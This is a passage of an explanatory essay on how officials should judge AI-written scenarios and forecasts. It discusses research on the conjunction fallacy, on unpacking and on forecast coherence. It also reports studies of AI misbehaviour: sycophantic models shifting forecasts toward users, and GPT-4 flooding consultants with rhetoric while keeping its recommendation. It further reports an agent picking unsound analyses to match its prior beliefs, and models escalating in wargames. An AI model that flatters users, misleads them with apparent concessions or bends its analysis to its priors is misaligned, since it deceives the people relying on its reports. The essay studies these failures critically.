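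Seven senior specialists reviewed the risks the agents listed for three of the products and found the lists broad and sometimes surprising. They also discarded risks that would apply to any AI product or that the product could not plausibly cause, and they added 19 of their own, including electronic waste from discarded toys. The grain ministry could reasonably use such a list the same way, collecting possible dangers from the agents and then having people who know the strait remove the weak ones and look for any that are missing.

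### What scenarios are for

Scenario planners could reply that the likelihood-ratio argument is directed against a claim they never made. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe a method taught at Oxford in which a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". Such a scenario is meant to challenge the "ghost scenario", the future that an organisation's current strategy assumes, often without anyone having written it down.

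Fazer, a Finnish food company, listed 15 such assumptions, many of them about its supply of raw materials. Twenty senior staff worked on eight of them in a two-day workshop, and language models helped with the analysis and writing. In one scenario, measures against climate change failed and important crops suffered. The company had mostly treated climate change as a matter of cutting its emissions, and the scenario made managers consider how climate change would affect their suppliers. They could do this without knowing how probable the scenario was.

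The grain ministry has a ghost scenario too. Its calculation assumes that a reserve would prevent the entire loss of 80 million. A scenario in which the strait stays closed for seven months might lead an official to ask how long the reserve would last. If it would prevent only 60 million of the loss, its average benefit at a 20% chance of closure would be 12 million, exactly what it costs. The case for buying, which had been clear, would then be evenly balanced, even though the chance of closure hasn't changed. In another scenario, the ministry's supplier might ban exports while the strait stays open, which would make a second supplier worth considering.

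A scenario can be very useful without being evidence that its events will happen. Planners have to resist using it as a forecast, because a story that has helped a ministry find a weakness in its plan will seem important, and people may then treat it as likely.

### Whether officials should write their own

Tim Harford, an economics columnist, argues that much of the value of forecasting and scenario planning lies in doing them. He compares this to essay writing, where someone who has a language model write the essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting and revising. Scenario work also brings experts and decision-makers together to consider the unexpected. He cites a finding by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation.

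In the OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, two foresight specialists describe having a chatbot write scenarios for their own strategy meetings. They similarly say that scenarios "on their own have no value" apart from the learning and decisions that follow. They add that scenarios made by people have special value when making them prompts reflection. But the two specialists had minutes to produce something that normally takes weeks, so their alternative to using the chatbot was to have no scenarios at all.

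The argument is sensible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. The tournament finding concerns people who made scored forecasts, a different task from writing stories, and it doesn't compare people who wrote scenarios with people who read good ones. The corporate cases don't settle it either. At Fazer and at Unum, a British insurer, managers argued over the assumptions and language models turned the results into narratives. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed for narratives by 50% and for videos by 40%, but two of the four co-authors work at those companies. Neither company ran the exercise without the workshops to see what would be lost.

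If the benefit comes from thinking, it probably depends more on who chooses the assumptions and the sequence of events than on who writes the sentences. At Unum, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs or that it displaces workers, and worked out how each future could come about. The grain ministry could do a similar exercise in an afternoon. Its officials would list their plan's assumptions, sketch how each might fail, and only then ask the system for failures they had missed. If they began with the system's three pages, they might spend the afternoon discussing details of its story, such as the fishing crew, instead of their own assumptions.

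### Marking observation, inference and invention

A document that mixes real reports, reasoning and fiction should show which is which. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025), a review of how different disciplines think about the future, recommends distinguishing known facts from what is probable, what rests on judgement and what is speculation. A generated scenario needs only three marks, plus a fourth for any stated probability. A marked version of the ministry's document might contain the sentences below.

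| Sentence | Mark | What the reader needs beside it |
|---|---|---|
| "On 3 March an insurer withdrew its cover for the strait." | Observation | The bulletin, its date, and the name of the official who opened it |
| "Most shipowners will not sail without cover." | Inference | The facts it rests on, and what would count against it |
| "A naval exercise runs four days too long." | Invention | Nothing, because no source exists |
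| "The strait has a 20% chance of closing within a year." | Forecast | The system, the date, the settling rule and the record |

Labels that separate real events from invented ones belong on individual sentences, because a warning on the first page is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a briefing. Sentences that combine the two need splitting first. For example, "After the insurer withdrew its cover, the navy extended its exercise" joins a real event to an invented one, and a reader who recognises the insurer's withdrawal may believe that the navy extended its exercise.

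The system can propose the marks, but an official has to check each observation against its source. Unum's staff similarly treated the model's output as raw material and went back to the original documents. If nobody can find the source of a sentence, it should count as invented until someone does, however reasonable it sounds. The OECD adds that users should disclose where they used AI, and that AI-generated scenarios are unfit for official publication without thorough review.

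The official can then delete every sentence marked as invented and read what is left. In the grain ministry's case, she would delete the sentences about the arrested crew and the exercise that ran too long, and keep the one about the insurers only if she had found the bulletin.

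## Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Deleting the invented sentences does not make the official forget them. She has pictured the arrest of the fishing crew, and picturing it can raise how likely she thinks a closure is, even though she knows nobody reported an arrest. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, often by testing whether people follow one simple rule of probability.

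Under the conjunction rule, a story can't be more probable than any one of its events. Every future in which a coastal state arrests a fishing crew and the strait closes is also one in which the strait closes, but the strait could also close for other reasons.

The probability that a whole chain of events happens is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Five steps at 80% each have a joint probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. At 70% each, the joint probability is 17%.

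The ministry's scenario has about five steps: the arrest, the naval exercise that runs too long, the insurers' withdrawal, the shipowners' refusal to sail, and thirty days without a grain ship. An official who finds each step 80% likely is giving the whole story a probability of 33%, which unknowingly contradicts the system's forecast of 20% for closure by any route. Even if the strait could close in no other way, five equally likely steps could be at most 72% likely each. If one closure in ten happened this way, the story would have a probability of 2%, and each step would be about 46% likely, slightly less likely than not, even though the story reads as if each event leads naturally to the next.

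A plan is also a story, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the reserve depends on six steps, from finding a seller to keeping the grain dry, and each has a 95% chance of success. The plan then has a 26% chance of failing, even though each step looks unlikely to fail.

### The invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested the rule on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and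 suspension together.

Students made the same mistake about floods. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood.

No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The experiment also doesn't show which group was wrong. An invasion of Poland may have been the most likely cause of a break, and the people who didn't read about it may have overlooked it. In that case their 0.14% forecast of a break was too low, and reading the story would have improved it. Tversky and Kahneman allow that either group could have been wrong. They add that they designed their problems to produce mistakes, so the results don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary work.

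Many people break the rule even when they see both versions together. In the best-known problem, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. A large majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". When people were told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two correctly.

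### Four sources of credibility

The first source is coherence, where the events seem to cause or explain one another. Tversky and Kahneman told students about Mr. F., a man chosen at random from a health survey, and asked which was more probable. 58% chose "has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "has had a heart attack". Another group saw a version in which the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., and 29% made the error. Each fact was as probable as before, so the link between age and heart attacks must have accounted for much of the error.

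Adding a motive to an event, like adding a cause, can make it seem likelier. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a secretive businessman by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did, even though the motive rules out killings for any other reason. In similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not the first thing a reader would think of. A good scenario writer looks for such motives, and a language model asked for a plausible story presumably produces them too.

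An event that is easy to imagine can seem likelier, even without an argument for what would cause it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Some students also had to explain the victory, but this made no further difference, so imagining it was apparently enough. In a second experiment, with 93 undergraduates, imagining a good season for a football team made people more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but did not change how many wins they predicted. A vivid story may therefore affect an official's answer to "Will the strait close?" more than her answer to "How many ships will pass in March?"

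People tend to rate trivia statements as slightly truer when the print is easy to read. A well-edited scenario might likewise seem likelier, even though editing the text doesn't make the event more likely. The trivia result may not carry over, however, because judging whether a statement is true is a different task from estimating the probability of a future event.

Repetition makes trivia statements seem truer too, which is one of the more reliable findings in the field. People who repeatedly imagine a future event also find it more plausible, at least if the event is emotional. In a ministry, the same three-page forecast might appear in a briefing, then on a slide, then in a speech by the deputy minister. By the third time, the closure it describes will seem familiar, and an official may not remember that all three mentions came from one request to one AI system.

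These effects call for different precautions. Cutting the scenario down to five plain lines would remove the polish and most of the pictures, but it would still be coherent. An official has to ask how often each step has followed from the one before to counter the effect of coherence, and trace each copy to its origin to counter the effect of repetition.

### Many stories about one event

Several scenarios can distort an estimate even if each gets a modest probability. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) argues that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a description listing specific possibilities gets a higher probability than one that covers the same possibilities without naming them. Psychologists call this unpacking. In one experiment, participants estimated that natural causes account for 58% of American deaths. Other participants estimated 18% for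 cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

Participants might have reasoned that an experimenter wouldn't ask about a cause unless it was important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was obviously random, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

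Doctors do the same with patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and randomly gave each of them one of four outcomes to judge:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
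| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of the four must happen, so the total should be 100%. The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students gave the patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and a 21% chance of dying during it, a total of 99%. This suggests that people's estimates are inflated when they compare specific possibilities with a vague remainder, and that the bare question "Will the strait close?" does not have this effect.

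Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same case of fever and headache. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a head scan. When it also listed four other conditions, 32% did.

Philip Tetlock found similar inflation among specialists in world politics. In scenario exercises described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, they worked through stories of how each of several futures could come about, then gave those futures probabilities that added up to more than one. The effect was stronger among the experts he calls foxes, who draw on many perspectives, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. But foxes learn better from real events. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Jason Collins reports that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their estimates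 by about 59% as much as they should have under probability theory, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

Judgments about the past show the same trade-off. Tetlock and Lebow found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that experts committed to a general theory tended to reject claims that history could easily have turned out differently. But the more effort experts put into exploring alternative histories, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

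Suppose the ministry's official reads eight scenarios, each with a different route to closure, and gives each a 6% chance, for a total of 48%. She still thinks the strait has an 80% chance of staying open, so her probabilities add up to 128%. If she notices and scales everything down to 100%, closure comes to 37.5%, nearly twice the original 20%. Scaling can't solve the problem because she has split only closure into separate scenarios.

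The better remedy is to unpack both sides. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. In one of their experiments, hospital doctors assessing a young woman's abdominal pain gave gastroenteritis a 31% chance when the list named only two diagnoses and "none of the above", but 16% when it named three more. The official could similarly ask for eight accounts of how the strait stays open, such as the fishing talks succeeding or a naval escort reassuring the insurers. This should make her estimates less lopsided, though it gives her no new information about the strait.

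### What is disputed

Many researchers have reproduced the conjunction error, so the debate is mostly about its causes and how easily people can avoid it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when problems use frequencies instead of probabilities. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews their 1996 exchange and sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme, but much less with his attempt to discredit the earlier findings.

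Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported in 1983 that students made far fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men in the survey fitted each description, 25% made the same error. That fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

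These students could compare their two answers, but in another experiment separate groups each answered one question about four pages of a novel. One group's typical estimate was 13.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing", and the other's was 4.7 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second estimate should have been at least as high as the first. Asking for counts therefore doesn't prevent the error when people see only one of the two questions. Similarly, advanced students trained in statistics did better on the Linda problem only in the versions that made the comparison most obvious.

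The ministry could therefore ask its officials two questions on the same page. Of 1,000 years like this one, in how many does the strait close? In how many does it close after the arrest of a fishing crew? Someone who answers 200 to the first will probably see that the second answer has to be smaller.

The evidence on unpacking is less certain. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the probabilities people give to the parts can add up to less than 100% as well as more. Listing unusual examples can lower an estimate, because readers judge the whole category by those examples. Giving numbers can also lower it. In experiments published in 2022, people who learned the small probability of each route to an outcome then thought the outcome less likely, even when they also knew the total. An official might therefore underestimate a 20%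 risk when it is presented as eight scenarios each marked "2.5%", but overestimate it when the same scenarios have no numbers.

There is also evidence that thinking in scenarios can improve forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, some volunteers learned to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases worked. But the volunteers also learned to make their probabilities add up to 100% and to avoid predicting too much change, which are precautions against the errors in Tetlock's exercises. The result supports teaching people to use scenarios carefully, but it provides little evidence about officials who only read one.

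### When a machine writes the story

There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people judged the probability of an event after reading an AI-written scenario about it. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, such as the shifts in plausibility ratings in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. Nothing suggests that the older effects depend on a human author, since participants in those experiments mostly read a line or two of text by an unnamed researcher. For now, any answer about whether AI makes the effects stronger has to rest on how AI changes the supply of stories.

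The most obvious change is that scenarios now take much less time to write. A three-page scenario used to take a team several days. Suppose a ministry knew of 50 dangers and its staff could write up only five a year. If they chose sensibly, a written scenario was a sign that the danger was among the more serious ones. A language model can write up all 50 in an afternoon, so the existence of a scenario no longer indicates how serious the danger is. An official who still treats it as a sign of importance will worry too much about most of the 50.

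AI also removes a difficulty that may have kept people's estimates down. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because the last few were so hard to find. An official who tries to think of twelve ways the strait could close, and gets stuck after five, might likewise conclude that closing it is hard. If a model lists all twelve in seconds, she never gets stuck. The difficulty wasn't a very good guide to the real risk, but it could hold her estimate down, and she may not notice that it's gone.

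Evenly polished prose could also make a story seem likelier than it is. In a human draft, a weak step often shows because the writer has hurried past it or filled the gap with a vague phrase. A language model can describe a step that has never happened as smoothly as one that happens in half of all disputes.

An experiment on this would be fairly cheap. One group would estimate the chance of closure from a factual summary, a second would also read an AI-written scenario, and a third would read one of the same length by a human analyst. If people's estimates typically vary by 15 percentage points, about 140 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of reading a scenario. A fourth group could read an AI-written story in which the strait stays open, to test whether the effect is equally strong in reverse.

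### "Synthetic foresight" in nuclear crises

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues that generative AI merges forecasting with foresight, the exploratory work that scenarios are meant for. In his account, it produces imagined futures that are so detailed and seem so precise that leaders treat them as predictions. He calls this "synthetic foresight" and expects it to make nuclear crises less stable in three ways.

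- Planners come to regard extreme outcomes as normal. If a system keeps generating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity near Taiwan, planners may build that response into their plans and doctrine, however improbable it is.
- Leaders misread an opponent's intentions because a system labels an ambiguous act as hostile. In 2025, Iran answered American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way designed to avoid casualties. Human analysts saw the restraint, but Johnson argues that an AI system might have recorded only aggression.
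- Each side's precautions confirm the other side's fears. One country raises its alert level because of a simulation, its opponent sees this and mobilises, and the first country's system counts the mobilisation as proof that it was right.

The psychological experiments give the first some support, because it relies on repetition and on how easily people can imagine an event. The second is a claim about how well AI systems interpret military behaviour. Researchers could test it on past crises, but the Iranian example describes only what a system might have done. Unlike the other two, the third would change the real danger of war as well as people's beliefs about it.

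Johnson illustrates the thesis with two fictional crises, which he wrote with the help of language models. In one, set in 2028, an American system called Starfire estimates an 82% probability that China will launch missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An admiral overrules the officers who urge caution and raises the alert level. China mobilises in response, and Starfire increases its estimate to 95%. A competent analyst could catch the mistake in that last step. If China would almost certainly mobilise after an American alert whether or not it had planned to strike, the mobilisation should hardly change the 82% estimate.

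The story makes the danger easy to understand, but it can't show that it is likely. Like the story about the fishing crew, it depends on a chain of events: a badly wrong forecast, an admiral who ignores his officers and a Chinese command that misreads the alert. The officers are reacting to a stated probability as well as to the system's animated missile tracks, so the story is at least as much about relying too heavily on a poor forecast as about mistaking a scenario for a forecast.

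The real evidence Johnson cites is mixed. Language models have repeatedly escalated conflicts in simulated wargames, which is worrying but doesn't show how leaders would respond to their advice. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, the human players took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the AI's reasoning. Delay can be dangerous in a crisis, but it is the opposite of a machine rushing people into war. Johnson accepts that the three effects are not inevitable and that well-designed systems could support restraint. His thesis is best read as a set of hypotheses, which he proposes to test in wargames with people and AI systems.

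Other scholars expect AI to widen the range of options that leaders see. Holmes and Wheeler argue that its unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an opponent's point of view and find ways to hold back. Johnson himself, in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, argued for using imagined nuclear scenarios to challenge conventional thinking. Such scenarios may help because analysts are often reluctant to warn of improbable disasters, since these warnings usually turn out to be wrong. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter attributed part of the failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor to a reluctance to make bold assertions.

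There is little direct evidence for either view, and the two are less opposed than they look. A vivid scenario that raises an official's estimate of a disaster's probability from 1% to 3% improves her forecast if the true figure is 4% and makes it worse if the true figure is 0.5%.

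## How models respond when a planner questions them

An official who doubts the 20% forecast can question the system that produced it, much as she would an analyst. She might say that 20% sounds low, ask whether the system is sure, or rephrase the question. This takes almost no effort, and if the forecast is the same after an hour of questions, it will feel well tested.

Questioning ought to change a forecast when it brings out a new fact or exposes a mistake, and otherwise leave it alone. AI systems can fail at this in three ways:

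- **Giving way.** The official says that she expects 40%, and the system moves from 20% to 30% although she has offered no reason. Researchers call this sycophancy.
- **Arguing harder.** She asks whether the system is sure and gets two more pages in defence of 20%, with no new evidence about the strait.
- **Changing with the wording.** The system gives "closes" 20% in one chat and "stays open" 70% in another.

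### Giving way

It can be reasonable for a model to move somewhat towards the official's view, because she may know something the model doesn't. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this from flattery in *BASIL*. They gave models evidence and asked for the probability of an outcome. They then asked again, adding that a named person believed the outcome would happen, and a third time with "I" in place of the name. If a model's estimate moves further for "I" than for the named person, the information in the opinion can't easily explain the difference, because nothing in the prompt suggests that the user is better informed.

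One of the researchers' three tasks was to forecast how conversations such as negotiations would end, and the other two concerned moral and cultural judgments. The table shows how each model's average shift, measured in log odds, would change a forecast of 20%.

| Model | A stranger believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.7% | 27.1% |
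| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.3% | 44.4% |

GPT-4o mini would shift about seven points toward the user's view, but it would shift nearly six points toward anyone's. The two smallest models in the table deferred much more to the user specifically. None of these models was a leading one even in 2025, so the table is more useful for learning how to measure the problem than for judging how large it is now.

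In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested newer models, though on factual multiple-choice questions instead of forecasts. They added a claim that contradicted the model's answer and varied who made it. The model had been right and the claim wrong on half the questions, and the reverse was true on the other half. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claimed answer 21% of the time when the user gave it without support, and 27% of the time when it came from a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time.

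Neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 5 should satisfy a planner. Sonnet 5 accepted claims from almost anyone, while Opus 5 was only slightly more likely to accept a claim from a textbook than one from a user with no evidence. Instructions against sycophancy didn't solve this, because they made models less responsive to good sources as well as to users. Across the leading models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. If a ministry tells its system to ignore officials' opinions, the system may therefore also give too little weight to a diplomatic cable.

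Shapira and colleagues also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, but this made little difference. The behaviour therefore seems to come less from a tendency to please the user than from a general tendency to treat any claim in the prompt as evidence. If so, an email in the source file that mentions the deputy minister's expectation of 40% could move the forecast even though nobody asked the system to agree with him. The effect may be larger for forecasts than for exam questions, since a model that has learned the answer to an exam question is probably harder to sway. This is a guess, as these experiments didn't test it.

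Sycophancy can also affect which facts the system reports. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models it as a sampling problem, in which the user's stated view influences what the user is shown. Suppose the official says she expects a closure and the system replies with two insurers' bulletins that support her. The bulletins may be real, but if the system picked them because they agreed with her, they deserve little more weight than the bulletin it picked for a story that had to end in closure.

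The wording of a challenge also affects how a model responds. According to *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), earlier work found that "Are you sure?" often makes a model change its answer, even though the question contains no information about the subject. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic after statements than after questions, and more sycophantic when the user wrote in the first person. Asking "What evidence would justify 40%?" is therefore safer than saying "I think it's 40%".

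### Arguing harder

The best-known evidence of the opposite failure comes from Boston Consulting Group. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues studied consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Their paper is called *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, and they described the results in MIT Sloan Management Review in February 2026. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that they logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's output. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. The two numbers would fit together if only 72 of the 244 did any checking.)

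When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, logic and its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded people with analyses they hadn't requested. Lifshitz blames a design that aims at "adoption and stickiness". That may be right, but the logs contain only what GPT-4 wrote and can't show why it wrote it.

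Another reason for caution is that many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, which an honest analyst would also answer with more justification. The consultants who pressed hardest may also have received the weakest answers, and that might explain the extra rhetoric better than the pressing does. Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that stuck to its recommendation wasn't necessarily wrong. The study is good evidence that this happens, but it gives little indication of how often a current system would do it with a forecast.

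GPT-4 told consultants that they were right and apologised to them, but it didn't change its recommendation. An official who judges the system by its tone could think she has changed its forecast when she hasn't. She can check by writing down the probability before and after each challenge, and listing any facts in the reply that she hadn't seen before. If the reply contains no new facts, its length is no reason to be more confident.

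Newer systems are probably better at arguing than GPT-4 was. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Moody points out in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* that participants spent an average of 14 minutes on these conversations, more than most people give to opposing views in daily life. That caveat is weaker for a ministry, where an official might well spend an hour on one forecast.

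The finding concerns how far people moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. As with a persuasive rationale, if the system could have argued the official into 40% as easily as into 20%, her feeling convinced is almost no evidence about the strait. She can test this by opening a new session and asking for the best case for 40%. If it convinces her equally, she should go back to the facts that appear in both cases.

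### The same evidence under different names

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the names in a question change what an AI agent concludes from the same data. In the geopolitical part, agents received 843 synthetic records: 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs. They estimated the probability that an attacker would achieve decisive success in 2028 and had to answer yes or no to whether it exceeded 50%. Depending on the run, the records were about China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or an unnamed state and an unnamed island. The numbers were the same in every run, and Yang had constructed them so that the true probability was 58%.

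The agents gave Turkey a higher probability of success than China. They answered "yes" most often for Turkey, less often for the unnamed states, and least often for China. This mostly matched the beliefs Yang had measured beforehand by asking each agent 162 times which of two such outcomes was more likely. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose yes-or-no answers stayed largely the same regardless of the names.

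The gaps were widest in a medical version of the experiment, where agents decided whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were the same, but the exposure was named as either alcohol use or COVID-19 vaccination. The share of runs that found a harmful effect was 84 percentage points higher for alcohol with Claude Opus 4.8, 70 points higher with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 88 points higher with GLM-5.2. Effects on the Taiwan question were smaller, but the medical results show how much a name can change an agent's conclusion when the agent has strong beliefs about what is named.

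An agent can reasonably give different forecasts for two countries after reading the same packet. Suppose it thinks beforehand that China has a 30% chance of success and Turkey 60%, and the packet doubles the odds in each case. Its forecasts should then be 46% and 75%, which fall on opposite sides of 50% without any error of reasoning. A forecaster who knows something about Taiwan ought to use it. But a planner who asks what the packet shows may not realise that the answer also includes the agent's earlier opinion. If she then adjusts the forecast for her own view of China, which may come from the same newspapers as the agent's, she counts that view twice.

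GLM-5.2 also seems to have chosen its method partly by whether the result agreed with what it already thought, which is harder to defend. The medical records included the number of clinic visits and medications after the exposure, which a sound analysis would leave out. Including them hid a real harm in one set of data and created a false one in another. The agent preferred this unsound analysis in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs when it hid the harm, but in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs when it created one. If the agent had only believed that vaccines and alcohol need different methods, its preference on each topic would have been the same in both sets. Yang calls the evidence suggestive, and found it weaker in the geopolitical task.

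An agent could easily do the same with a packet about a strait. Suppose history points to 45%, experts to 55% and simulations to 65%. With equal weights the forecast is 55%, but with 80% of the weight on history and 10% on each of the others it is 48%. The agent could justify either weighting in a sentence, and a reader of the rationale would have no reason to object.

Clearer instructions reduced the problem. When Yang specified the quantity to estimate and pointed out which medical variables came after the exposure, GLM-5.2's gap fell from 88 points to 54. The ministry could set the weights for its sources before the system sees the packet. It could also run the packet once with the states' names removed. The difference between the two runs would show roughly how much of the 20% comes from the system's prior beliefs. The run without names isn't a better forecast, because it discards real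 knowledge.

### Checking that the answers fit together

Probabilities from separate questions have to be consistent. If the system puts "closes" at 20% and "stays open" at 70%, the total is only 90%, although exactly one of the two will happen. The 70% implies a 30% chance of closure, so the system has in effect given two different forecasts of closure.

At these prices, a ticket that pays 100 if the strait closes would cost 20, and one that pays 100 if it stays open would cost 70. Anyone who bought both for 90 would be certain to collect 100, a profit of 10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and probabilities are coherent if nobody can make one against them.

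*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) derives a way to reconcile the two forecasts, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of their odds. Here the odds of closure are 1 to 4 and 3 to 7, which gives a 24.7% chance that the strait closes. A simpler repair, 25% for closing and 75% for staying open, reduces the total squared error whatever happens. The total falls from 1.13 to 1.125 if the strait closes, and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it stays open. The gain is tiny because the repair adds no information about the strait.

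Other checks need equally little knowledge of the region:

- Closure by June can't be more probable than closure by December.
- Forecasts that depend on another event must average out to the overall forecast. If the fishing talks have a 40% chance of failing, and closure has a 44% chance if they fail and 15% if they succeed, the overall figure should be 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 26.6%. A system that also gives 20% has contradicted itself.

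*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports a thorough version of these checks on 15 models. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability that a share's next-day return would fall in various ranges, using a separate session for each question. In one especially bad case, a model gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.7% to the two combined.

The measure of incoherence is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. It also equals the smallest change that would make the whole set of probabilities coherent, measured by how far the probability that changes most has to move. For the ministry's 20% and 70%, that is five percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest average, about 0.2 points, and was nearly coherent on these questions. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, about 20 points, which is so incoherent that a planner could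 do little with its probabilities.

Coherence also depended on the prompt. Adding a news headline about the company made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase its incoherence tenfold. This is a problem for forecasting systems because they read a lot of news, some of it irrelevant.

Models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and the Brier score. A buyer can therefore use coherence to screen suppliers, since testing it takes an afternoon and doesn't require waiting for events. But the models' Brier scores differed much less than their coherence, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, and some of the models may have learned about the test period in training. The correlation is also across models, so it doesn't show that a coherent answer about the strait is more likely to be right than an incoherent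 one from the same model. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent.

Models have more trouble staying coherent when they have to update on evidence. Atwell and colleagues compared each model's updated probability with the one that followed from its own other answers by Bayes' rule. With direct questions, the typical gap was about 20 points for GPT-4o mini and 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule, but that recent ones that reason before answering and can run code do far better, sometimes calculating the correct answer exactly. Those exact answers came from an invented world of proteins in which the probability of each observation had a definite value. Nobody can supply such values for an insurer's withdrawal, so a model could do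 the arithmetic perfectly and still give a wrong forecast for the strait.

Filbry and colleagues also asked models related ForecastBench questions in separate chats and in a single chat. The single chat is the weaker test, because the model can see its earlier answers and make the new ones agree. A ministry that wants to know whether two forecasts agree should ask for them in separate chats.

### What developers say they want

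OpenAI and Anthropic have published standards that cover most of how their models should respond when questioned. OpenAI's Model Spec says the company's models should express uncertainty when it matters and not flatter users. The 2025 version adds that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated in its confidence and not sycophantic.

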